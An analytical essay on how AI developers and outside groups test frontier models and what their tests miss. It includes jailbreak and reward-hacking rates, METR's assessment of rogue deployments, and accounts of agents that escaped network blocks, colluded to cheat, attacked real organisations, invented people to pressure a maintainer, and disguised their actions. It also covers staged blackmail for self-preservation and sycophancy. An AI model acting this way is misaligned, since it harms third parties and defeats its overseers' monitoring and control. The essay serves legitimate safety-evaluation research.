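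Even with these flaws, the exchange covered situations that OpenAI hadn't prioritised. OpenAI says these included Anthropic's tests of whistleblowing, "bizarre behavior", and spirituality and gratitude. It also says that Anthropic's findings on misuse and sycophancy generally matched work already under way.

An exchange can't reveal a blind spot that both companies share. Anthropic's report, quoted in VentureBeat's *OpenAI Anthropic cross tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks*, says that no single team can explore all the useful ideas for evaluations. Two teams can explore more, but both of these teams studied what models try to do in artificial situations, and neither estimated how often such situations arise or whether the harmful action would succeed.

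Commercial rivalry makes these arrangements fragile. Around the same time, Anthropic blocked OpenAI's general access to Claude over an alleged breach of contract. It said it would keep allowing access for benchmarking and safety evaluations, but The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach* notes that Anthropic didn't clarify whether OpenAI would still qualify.

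A developer can test a rival's models without an exchange, since anyone can pay to use a public model. Participants in Anthropic's fellowship programme worked with Thinking Machines Lab, another AI developer, to write more than 300,000 scenarios in which a model must choose between competing principles. Anthropic reports that responses often differed greatly between models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, and between models from the same company. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) extended Anthropic's earlier work on blackmail with cases of models sabotaging code, assisting fraud, mislabelling data and coaching whistleblowers. One-way testing can show where a rival's model fails by the tester's standard, but the tester doesn't get the rival's private tests in return.

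### Twenty-two system cards

Readers who want to compare developers usually have only the system cards. In *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) collected 22 of them in September 2026. The cards total about 476,000 words, which would take about 32 hours to read at 250 words a minute.

The cards have relatively little direct evidence in common. Some concentrate on capability benchmarks, while others give much more space to safety tests or the decision to release. Some report dozens of measurements and others only a handful. Even when two developers report the same benchmark, they may have used different versions, subsets of the tasks, tools or amounts of reasoning.

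Campsie and colleagues acknowledge that developers often write a new test because the old ones no longer capture the risks they care about, and that saturated tests need replacing. But each replacement breaks the comparison with earlier models, so a developer that improves its tests every few months can leave readers unable to tell whether its models are getting safer. Running both the old and new tests on one generation of models would help, and would take little work compared with writing the new test.

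Their collection has since grown to 28 cards from nine developers on Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a companion website. Sixteen of the 28 come from OpenAI and Anthropic, so the collection mostly reflects what these two companies test rather than what the industry as a whole tests.

### The same outside test for every model

Outsiders can avoid much of this by running the same tests on every developer's models. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026) does this for seven models that handle text or images, and criticizes safety evaluations for usually being limited to a single medium or threat model. The largest continuing effort may be Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which has 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. Gray Swan, an AI security company, keeps its test questions private so that they don't end up in training data.

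The figures below are for three models released in November 2026. For the two kinds of weapon, they show the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds. For reward hacking, they show how often an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Lower is better throughout.

| Model | Chemical misuse | Biological misuse | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
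| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

The three models rank in the same order on all three hazards, but the gaps between them vary. Gemini 4 Neon is about twice as easy to break as Astra on biology and four times as easy on chemistry, and it cheats ten times as often. It isn't surprising that the first two columns agree, because both measure resistance to similar attacks. Reward hacking involves no attacker, so it is more interesting that it gives the same order. Perhaps a developer that takes care over one hazard takes care over others. But with only three models, two of them from OpenAI, this is mostly a comparison of two companies. Models from one company can also differ a lot. Gemini 4 Hydrogen, which Google released six days before Neon, cheated in 18.6% of runs.

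The size of a gap also depends on how persistent the attacker is. If attempts were independent, someone who tried 50 times to get help with chemical weapons would succeed at least once with Astra about 51% of the time, and with Neon about 95% of the time. The fourfold difference for one attempt would shrink to less than twofold. Real attempts aren't independent, since a trick that fails once will often fail again, so these figures are probably too high.

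Gray Swan has its own view of what could go wrong. It lists four catastrophic risks (chemical, biological, harmful manipulation and loss of control) and five general ones, including bias and security. OpenAI, by contrast, dropped manipulation from its Preparedness Framework. Gray Swan has no separate category for cyberattack, which OpenAI and Google both track. It also puts reward hacking under loss of control, a risk for which xAI once used a test of lying under pressure. A model could do well on a reward hacking test and badly on a lying test, and each company would report its result as evidence about loss of control.

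Coverage is uneven within the tracker too. Gray Swan reports 16 results for GPT-6.2 Astra and eight for Gemini 4 Neon, and has tested 54 models for chemical misuse but only 20 for reward hacking. It also has a commercial interest in the field. Gray Swan's *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* offers developers evaluations rigorous enough to cite in their model cards. Gray Swan has published an independence policy, and that interest doesn't make its results wrong, but outsiders can't check its private questions.

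### A different attacker or a different setting

Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* shows more clearly how much the threat model can matter. Cisco, which sells security products, attacked 15 models both with single messages and with conversations in which the attacker keeps adapting. The two success rates differed by more than 15 percentage points for eight of the models. Attacks on Gemini 3 Pro and a version of Grok 4.1 Fast succeeded more often in conversation, by more than 54 points each, while attacks on all three of Amazon's Nova models succeeded less often. Single-message attacks worked on Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 at almost the same rate, 2.19% and 2.74%, but attacks in conversation worked 11.16% and 24.68% of the time.

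But Cisco also found that turning on reasoning in Grok 4.1 Fast cut the success of conversational attacks by 44.83 points, with the same attacker, goal and scoring. Two organisations could therefore publish scores for this model 45 points apart only because one had left reasoning off, and a reader might wrongly suppose that they had different attackers in mind. Readers can tell what caused such a gap only if testers publish their settings, and ideally testers would run each model in more than one setting.

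Some differences between developers are too large to be explained by settings alone. The research group FAR.AI measured the cost of getting past the safeguards of four models under identical conditions. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that FAR.AI broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each, and Grok's weakest area for $24. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack it tried. A price is easier to connect to a threat model than a percentage, because one can ask whether the feared attacker has $300. It is less informative about attackers who already know a working method and can reuse it for almost nothing.

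### METR's report on four companies

METR moved further away from benchmarking in its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026. It assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI as companies, including the most capable models they were using internally. METR's *November 2025 Progress Report* (2025) had limited the project to near-term risk from loss of control. The results therefore don't show whether criminals could use these models to make weapons, and they don't cover persuasion, bias or most of the other harms listed above.

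METR's *Progress Report March* (2026) examined whether AI agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without any human's knowledge or permission. METR considered what the agents were able to do, whether they would try, and whether the AI companies' safeguards would stop them. It concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small rogue deployment, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one going if the company made shutting it down a priority. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

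The capability findings broadly support the arguments that Google and Anthropic base on what their models can't do. Agents could complete software projects that would take a person days or weeks, provided that progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategy, stealth and anticipating an opponent. METR's summary gives these findings for the four companies together, without ranking them.

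To judge whether agents would try to cause harm, METR relied mainly on incidents collected from system cards, private reports from AI companies, and its own tests in which agents cheated. It rated each incident by how far the agent knowingly went beyond what the user wanted and how much the agent did to hide this. METR put little weight on propensity benchmarks or staged demonstrations of misalignment, which were most of what OpenAI and Anthropic had exchanged a year earlier.

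The staged scenarios and the collected incidents give rather different pictures of a misaligned model. In Anthropic's scenarios, every model would resort to blackmail to keep itself running. In METR's incidents, agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish a hard task or appear to have finished it. METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain lasting power outside artificial scenarios. This suggests that a test suite built around self-preservation would have missed what was then the more common problem, though the rarer one could do more damage.

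Evidence from incidents is also biased, because it includes only what someone noticed. A company with good monitoring will find more incidents than a careless one and may look worse as a result, and METR found that the quality of monitoring varied. An agent that concealed its actions well enough would not appear in the collection. METR also found that agents were still poor at stealth, so this is less of a worry for the models of early 2026 than it will be for their successors.

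## Harms the tests were not looking for

Incidents like the ones METR collected can also help us work out how a particular harm got past a particular set of tests. There are at least three ways this can happen:

- The harm isn't on the developer's list, so nobody builds a test for it.
- The harm is on the list, but the developer tests for it in the wrong setting.
- Someone sees a warning, but other evidence or priorities outweigh it.

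These misses need different fixes. A new benchmark can fill a gap in the list, but it does little for a developer that launched despite a warning. That developer needs to change what can stop a launch. Most of the cases below involve more than one kind of miss.

### Flattery and emotional reliance

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning too agreeable. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI could see that something was wrong by April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

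The update had done well on OpenAI's formal checks, which included questions about mathematics, coding, chat and personality, as well as safety tests. OpenAI then gave it to a small group of users in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to the old and new versions. The safety tests that could block a launch were mostly about malicious users seeking help with something harmful, though they also covered high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health.

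Sycophancy harms the person asking, with no malicious user involved. That person may well enjoy the answer, so the harm can be counted as a success in an A/B test. Even if every harmed user complained, average approval could still rise. Suppose, with invented figures, that users approve of 70% of the old model's answers. The new model flatters people and gets 73% approval in 99 conversations out of 100, but does real damage in the other one and gets no approval there. Overall approval rises to about 72.3%.

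One change in the update also trained the model on user approval, by rewarding answers that got a thumbs-up. OpenAI thinks this weakened the training signal that had been limiting sycophancy. The A/B test relied partly on the same kind of rating, so it was poorly suited to detect a fault that those ratings had helped to cause.

OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy. Staff had been discussing the problem in GPT-4o for a while, and researchers were studying emotional reliance. But nobody had turned this work into a required pre-launch test.

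Some of the expert staff who tried the model before launch also warned that it "felt" slightly off, although several were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI weighed this impression against good test scores and happy users and decided to launch, which it later said was a mistake.

Hindsight can make us judge the decision to launch despite testers' doubts too harshly. If expert testers feel vaguely uneasy about most updates, a rule that stops every launch they dislike would block many harmless ones. A fair judgment depends on how often such doubts had proved unfounded, a figure OpenAI does not give in its account. The missing test is harder to excuse, because the company already knew about the risk.

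Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* contrasts the lack of a sycophancy test with OpenAI's public promise of "rigorous measurement" and concludes that the release was premature. OpenAI had measured a great deal, but not sycophancy. That same month, it had dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework. Keeping the persuasion tests probably wouldn't have helped much, since they measure whether a model can change someone's mind, while a sycophantic model tends to confirm what the person already thinks.

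After the rollback, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to block launches over problems with deception, reliability or personality, even when the only evidence is qualitative and the A/B results look good. This second change addresses the warning that had been outweighed, which a sycophancy benchmark alone would not have done. OpenAI also acknowledged that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, a change its tests had not kept up with.

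In October 2025, OpenAI announced in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* that it would add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests for future models. The tests already covered suicide and self-harm.

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight state attorneys general sued on October 14, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI replies that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on policies for the whole industry. The states' claims cover much more than one update that lasted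 a few days, and they are allegations, so we can't use them to judge whether the newer tests work.

### Sexualised images made with Grok

Around January 2026, people used xAI's Grok to turn photographs of real people into sexualised images without their consent. xAI had built Grok into the social network X, so a user could do this to a picture that someone else had posted.

Making such an image is malicious use in the ordinary sense, but the malicious use section of xAI's framework concentrates on large-scale harms such as weapons and cyberattacks. The images also fall outside California's definition of catastrophic risk, which the December 2025 edition of the framework addressed. That definition covers only single incidents, so it doesn't combine the harm done by a thousand people who each humiliate a different victim.

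The framework therefore did not list this harm, although it was easy to foresee because people had been making fake nude images with AI for years. The charge that xAI defined the risk away is still weak, because the harm was never severe enough to count by the framework's own standard. The better criticism is that a company offering an image generator on a social network needed more than a catastrophe framework and should have tested its other protections just as seriously.

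Ordinary refusal tests would probably not have been enough. *Intent Laundering* found that refusal scores depend heavily on alarming words, and a request to change someone's clothes in a photograph can be worded innocently. Many such tests also use only text. A realistic test would include photographs, requests in everyday language, and a user who keeps rewording the request after a refusal.

The clearest response so far is the EU AI Act's ban on nudification apps, which took effect on December 2, 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, quotes the new clauses. They prohibit selling, supplying or using an AI system that makes realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. They also ban systems that generate child sexual abuse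 material. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

According to Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, providers can put a system on the EU market only if it has adequate technical safeguards against such material, for example safe prompt design or abuse detection. This gives developers a strong reason to test their safeguards, but "adequate" doesn't define how well a system must perform. Consent is also difficult to test for. The same edit to a photograph may be lawful or unlawful depending on what the person in it agreed to, which neither the model nor the tester can tell from the image. A developer can make the model refuse all such edits of identifiable people, which is easy to test, or try to verify consent, which requires testing the whole product and not just the model.

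### Damage done during testing

Safety tests can cause harm, though developers usually think of them as a way to find it before it happens. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute each disclosed that models had attacked real people or organisations during cybersecurity tests. Meta made a similar disclosure about a model it was developing, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), a news report reprinted on US Representative Lieu's website.

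| | OpenAI | Anthropic | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main models | An internal research model | Two released models, an early version of a third and an internal research model | Claude Mythos 5 |
| Scale | About 700 agents joined the attack | 7 runs | 10 of 122 runs |
| Internet access | Blocked, but agents got around the block | Open by mistake | Open on purpose |
| How staff found out | A security alert | A review of old transcripts | A security alert |
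| Result | Break-ins at Hugging Face and in OpenAI's own research systems | Unauthorised access to real organisations' systems | Attempts to deceive and attack real people, with no known harm |

All three organisations were running capability tests on hard problems, with some of the usual safeguards turned off. The tests measured whether a model could break into a practice target, not whether it would leave real targets alone.

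OpenAI was already tracking hacking before this attack, partly because a model that was good at it might escape containment. But a check used to decide whether to release a model comes after training and evaluation, so it can't prevent damage done during either. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company never intended to release the model that drove the attack, so a release check for that model might never have taken place.

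#### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI let three outside researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, investigate the models' behaviour. Their paper, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, mostly about how to cheat on the test. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Many recognised that this was outside their task but joined in anyway.

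The test itself was part of the cause. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and some of these were impossible. These unsolved tasks were 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. The agents rarely gave up. They also tried to guard against a scoring rule that OpenAI wasn't using. As a result, much of the attack could not have improved their scores.

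OpenAI had monitors that read models' reasoning for signs of trouble, but they weren't running on these evaluations. OpenAI said in August that it had concentrated monitoring on internal use and its most advanced training runs, which it considered the highest-risk work. That was reasonable if evaluations were safe, but nobody seems to have tested that assumption. According to OpenAI, its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face. This estimate may be somewhat optimistic, because OpenAI made it after learning what to look for.

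There was a warning in this case too, when an internal team saw an agent in late May leaving messages for others and reaching the internet without permission. In early July, OpenAI's security team dealt with an outage that the agents had caused, closed off some of their access and let the evaluations resume. The people leading that response didn't know how much the agents had been communicating. The warning apparently never reached the people who could have acted on it, unlike the one about GPT-4o, which decision-makers heard but gave too little weight.

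We have only OpenAI's account of this part. Wijk and colleagues focused on the week from July 7 to July 13 and did not cover earlier events in training or OpenAI's own investigation. They had six days on site and about 1,300 transcripts, many so long that they had to use AI agents, which were often unreliable, to analyse them. In about 7% of the transcripts they checked, agents had successfully disguised some of their actions, though only on a small scale. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they note in the report.

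OpenAI has since built a test of how often a model compromises the surrounding computer systems while attempting the same tasks. The rate can be more than 100 times lower when the model runs with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. That is reassuring for customers, but it also means that tests of the finished product would have been a very poor guide to how the model behaved in OpenAI's research environment.

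On August 18, OpenAI wrote that it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". It now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and all evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. When it rated Astra Critical two weeks later, OpenAI said the model needed stronger safeguards during development as well as before release.

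#### Anthropic's review

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to look through its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, six of which led to unauthorised access at three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but an outside partner's test environment was connected to the internet by mistake. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January, in a set of transcripts the first review missed.

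In July, Anthropic thought these incidents were closer to operational failures than alignment failures, because the models seemed to believe that everything they attacked was part of a simulation. If so, the main fix is to disconnect the test from the internet. But if the models were looking for an excuse to continue, they might do something similar elsewhere.

By September, Anthropic had largely changed its mind. It re-ran Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript, with progressively clearer evidence that the targets were real. The model acknowledged a greater possibility of harm but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model, shown the same evidence without the earlier conversation, were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards finishing the task and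 that it was reckless about the consequences.

The result was different for Claude Opus 4.7, which had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Telling Opus 4.7 clearly what is off limits might therefore help a good deal, while Mythos 5 seems to need more than clear instructions.

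Anthropic's pre-release audits hadn't revealed misalignment this severe. The company had never tested its models on a hacking exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no permitted solution. But earlier system cards had described milder signs: Claude Fable 5 made excuses for price-fixing in a business simulation, and Claude Mythos Preview searched for users' credentials. Anthropic knew about both tendencies but not how much damage they could do in a long, unsupervised task with internet access.

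A few tests in the right setting would clearly have been more useful than thousands in the wrong one. Six bad runs out of 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500, and at that rate an audit of 500 independent scenarios would have only about a 2% chance of catching one. When UK AISI ran Mythos 5 on a hard task with open internet access, the model overstepped in 9 of 43 runs, or 21%. At that rate, ten runs would have about a 90% chance of revealing the problem. The two samples involve different tasks and mixes of models, so the rates aren't strictly comparable.

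Anthropic has added the missing kind of exercise to its pre-release tests. In a simulated version, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such action only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so it is unclear how they would behave with real targets.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason not to dismiss such results. In replications of the UK incident, Mythos 5 often justified attacks with invalid arguments that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models, and they recommend that testers treat bad behaviour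 as important evidence even when the model says it thinks it is in a simulation.

#### The UK institute's incident

UK AISI gave models internet access on purpose, so that they would have the same resources as a human attacker, whereas Anthropic had left access on by mistake. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs across seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took 19 actions against real people or organisations, and Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the most serious case, it tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer, who refused.

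AISI had considered the risk of open internet access and accepted it for earlier, weaker models, but admits that it didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough. Each more capable model was a reason to reconsider, though AISI didn't ignore any single warning. Thresholds in safety frameworks are supposed to prompt this kind of review, but developers usually apply them to the models being tested, not to the test conditions.

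Faulty tasks also contributed to this incident. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made it seem that the agent could succeed only by going beyond its task. But agents also overstepped in runs where they had what they needed to solve the problem properly, so fixing the instructions would not have prevented every case.

AISI now requires staff to justify internet access for each evaluation and is adding live monitoring and checks that tasks can be solved. AISI (2026) argues that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that open internet access is no longer standard in the institute's cyber tests.

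Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets similar rules for outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work earlier in the year, but says this effort missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". Under the new rules, testers should also phrase limits as instructions. If someone has set up the test wrongly, "You should not access the internet" still applies, whereas "You do not have internet access" becomes false and may encourage the model to think that whatever it finds is simulated.

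These rules apply to cybersecurity tests, but models have also overstepped in other work. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website and getting around restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considers these cases much less severe and says they had minimal real-world impact.

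### Incidents are a biased sample

Like METR's collection, these cases include only what someone noticed. Users saw within days that GPT-4o had become sycophantic, and many of the Grok images appeared on a public network. It is much less likely to be recorded as an incident when someone becomes dependent on a chatbot over a year or makes the same kind of image in private.

The testing incidents were less visible. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by late July had not noticed the intrusions, and the run from January came to light only in August. Anthropic might not have looked for these incidents if OpenAI had not disclosed its own.

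The design of a search for harmful behavior also reflects assumptions about what could go wrong. Anthropic eventually scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe as the four it knew about. Because the first stage of the scan looked for signs of internet access, the result is good evidence about models attacking systems on the internet but little evidence about models quietly doing poor safety research, which could happen without internet access.

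Rare catastrophes are the hardest harms to learn about from incidents. Suppose one untested harm happens 1,000 times a year and does 1 unit of damage each time, while another has a 1% chance of happening in any year and would do 100,000 units of damage. Both have an expected damage of 1,000 units a year. If people notice a tenth of the common cases, a developer will hear about the common harm roughly 100 times in the first year, but there is a 99% chance that it will hear nothing about the rare one. A developer that added tests only after incidents would then put all its effort into the common harm.

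Near misses help a little, because they show how a more serious incident might have happened. In several of the UK cases, AISI judged that the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. A more capable agent might have written more convincing messages or found a maintainer in more of a hurry.

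## How evaluators can find and report what they left out

Waiting for incidents to reveal what a test suite misses is slow and sometimes harmful. Evaluators can also search for omissions before anyone gets hurt, estimate how many remain, and tell readers about them.

### Starting from the structure of a system

Most threat models begin with a feared event, such as an attack with a virus, and work out how it could come about. Hazard analysis, a part of safety engineering, can begin with the system itself. In System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, analysts take four steps:

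1. They name the losses they want to prevent and the conditions that could lead to them.
2. They draw a diagram showing who or what can give commands, what the commands are, and what information comes back.
3. For each command, they ask what happens if nobody gives it, if someone gives it when it does harm, if it comes at the wrong time, or if it ends too soon or lasts too long.
4. For each unsafe case, they look for causes.

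Suppose a company runs an AI agent on hacking exercises inside an isolated network. An automated monitor can pause a run, and a security engineer decides when to restart it. The company wants to avoid damage to other people's computers. For the command "pause the run", the analysis might look like this:

| Problem with the command | What happens | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody gives it | The agent leaves the network and carries on | Nobody connected the monitor to this kind of run |
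| It does harm | The agent stops halfway through changing a real system | The monitor can't tell real systems from practice ones |
| It comes too late | The agent has already finished its attack | The monitor reads records once an hour |
| It ends too soon | The agent resumes with access it shouldn't have | The engineer doesn't know what the agent did earlier |

Evaluators don't have to guess the agent's motives or imagine a particular attack. They can also use the rows to design tests, such as starting one run of each kind and checking that the monitor detects it.

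The first and last rows resemble what went wrong before the attack on Hugging Face, when OpenAI's monitors weren't running on evaluations and staff let runs resume without knowing how much the agents had been communicating. Such rows are easy to write afterwards, so the resemblance doesn't prove that STPA would have prevented the attack. But gaps in safeguards aren't rare. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes an eleven-month gap in the company's classifiers that it hadn't noticed earlier. A test of how well a filter recognises dangerous requests won't reveal that the filter isn't running where it should be.

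Analysts using STPA can overlook failures that involve links missing from their diagram. OpenAI meant to keep its agents apart, so a diagram of the intended design would have shown no link between them. Analysts also need to draw unintended links that the system makes possible, which brings back some of the guesswork. In 2025 the researcher Simon Mylius applied STPA to a published safety argument about controlling an AI agent and found causes of failure that less structured methods might miss.

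### Searching without a fixed list

In an open-ended audit, investigators choose their questions based on what they find along the way. Anthropic researchers tried this in 2025 by training a model to have a hidden objective and asking four teams, who didn't know what it was, to investigate. Three teams found it. The fourth, which didn't, could only converse with the model, while the others could also examine its internal workings and training data. This is encouraging, but the teams knew there was something to find, whereas real auditors don't know whether there is.

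Auditors may also need to see a model before it is finished. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a misaligned model could do damage inside a company long before release, and that many risks depend as much on the procedures around a model as on the model itself. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes earlier joint work with OpenAI, in which researchers found that as reinforcement learning went on, models could increasingly favour what a grader would reward over what a user had asked for. Someone who tested only the final model might see this preference but would not see that training was strengthening it.

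Auditors can examine the tests as well as the model. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and retrain, OpenAI estimated how dangerous malicious users could make it. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how outside assessors spent several weeks reviewing the method. OpenAI changed the method in response to their recommendations, which is fairly direct evidence that outsiders can find gaps in a developer's tests.

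### Sampling real use

Evaluators can also find unexpected failures by building tests from what people do with a model. OpenAI takes real ChatGPT conversations, strips out identifying details, removes the last answer and has a new model write its own. Evaluators don't have to invent scenarios, and because the conversations are real, they give the model fewer signs that it is being tested.

In December 2025, OpenAI researchers reported that this method had revealed a habit in GPT-5.1 that evaluators would be unlikely to put on a list of feared harms. The model would use its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The researchers traced this to a training error that rewarded superficial use of the browser.

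The method is weaker for things people have only just started doing. The conversations come from users of older models, so they contain few examples of what a more capable model will make possible. A grader also has to recognise the failure, which is difficult if the harm builds up over months or happens after the conversation ends.

Testers need very large samples to check for rare failures. If they examine *n* randomly chosen conversations and find no case of a given failure, they can be 95% confident that its true rate is below about 3/*n*. After 10,000 conversations without one, the rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. On a service with 100 million conversations a day, that rate would mean up to 30,000 failures a day.

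### Keeping scenarios from the people who train the model

Developers can also hide some threat scenarios from their own training staff. Suppose a group writes 200 scenarios, gives the training team 100 of them and withholds the rest. After training, the model misbehaves in 2% of the shared scenarios and 12% of the hidden ones. Much of the improvement was probably specific to cases the team had seen, and 12% is the better estimate of how often the model will misbehave in new situations.

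The best evidence that this matters comes from Kutasov and colleagues, who found that training on cases like those in a test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, similarly complains that outsiders can't easily tell whether training simply taught models to game the industry's published alignment benchmarks.

Hidden scenarios stop working as a hidden test once the training team learns which ones the model failed and fixes those failures. If the same people wrote both halves, the hidden half may also contain only new examples of old ideas, so it would help to have outsiders write it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends something close to this, with auditors setting their own criteria instead of checking the ones a company has picked, and protecting those criteria against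 gaming.

### Estimating what nobody has found

Biologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by catching some, marking them and putting them back, then seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Testers could use this method, called capture–recapture, to estimate roughly how many kinds of failure they haven't found.

Suppose two teams separately examine the same model. Team A finds 40 types of failure, team B finds 30, and 12 types appear on both lists. Team A therefore found 12 of team B's 30, or 40%. If team B's list is a fair sample of all the failures there are, team A's 40 types are also about 40% of the total, so the total is

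40 × 30 / 12 = 100.

Between them the teams know of 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 types, which leaves an estimated 42 that nobody has seen.

The estimate assumes that the teams' discoveries are independent, meaning that team B is no more likely to find a failure because team A found it. Teams that have read the same papers and use the same tools will probably break this assumption. If shared habits raise the overlap to 24, the estimate becomes

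40 × 30 / 24 = 50.

The teams now know of 46 types, so only 4 seem to be missing. They appear to have almost finished, even though they have found fewer failures than before.

Suppose there are really 100 types, but 50 of them involve malicious users and both teams look only for those. If the teams searched independently and found 40 and 30 types, their lists would overlap by about 40 × 30 / 50 = 24. The estimate of 50 would then be correct for the half they searched, but the other 50 types would have no effect on it. Together the teams would have found 46 types, leaving 54 unseen.

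The estimate can also be too high, because teams that divide up the work to avoid duplication will overlap less. The teams also have to agree on when two descriptions refer to the same type of failure. Testers trained in the same small field are more likely to overlap too much than too little, so it seems sensible to treat the result as a rough minimum. The estimate also doesn't measure severity, and one unseen failure might matter more than the other 41.

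Software engineers have used capture–recapture since the 1990s to estimate how many bugs remain after people inspect a program. No one seems to have published an example of applying it to safety tests of a large AI model. The exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic came fairly close, because two teams tested the same six models, but neither team published a list of failure types that could be matched with the other's. Any developer with two red teams could try the method with little extra effort.

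### What a scope statement should contain

Evaluators also need to report the omissions they know about. A scope statement published with the results could do this in a page or two. It would include:

- **The harms they considered and rejected.** Without these, outsiders can't tell a deliberate decision from an oversight.
- **The reason for each rejection.** "Too unlikely", "too hard to measure" and "another team handles it" call for very different responses from a reader.
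- **The conditions they didn't test.** These might include long conversations, languages other than English, or agents with internet access.
- **The results that would have changed the conclusion.** Evaluators should write these down before testing starts.
- **Who made these decisions.** Readers will want to know whether that person could also be blamed for delaying the release.

For the gpt-oss review, OpenAI recorded which of the assessors' recommendations it adopted and explained why it rejected the others. The STREAM checklist for biological and chemical tests includes an item on what would falsify a developer's conclusion.

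Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) offers recommendations for designing, running and reporting safety tests. Anthropic acknowledges that when it calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means that the model "scored better on a set of evals someone built". It describes a safety evaluation as a test of whether the model did the right thing given a specific input. Asking this helps improve an individual test, but evaluators can ask it only about inputs someone has chosen, and a scope statement is mainly meant to address the others.

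Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation* advises researchers who want a share of the company's $5 million in grants for work on users' wellbeing. It tells them to define precisely what they are measuring, including what counts as a pass or a fail, and to note gaps in the evidence. It would be reasonable to ask the same of a system card.

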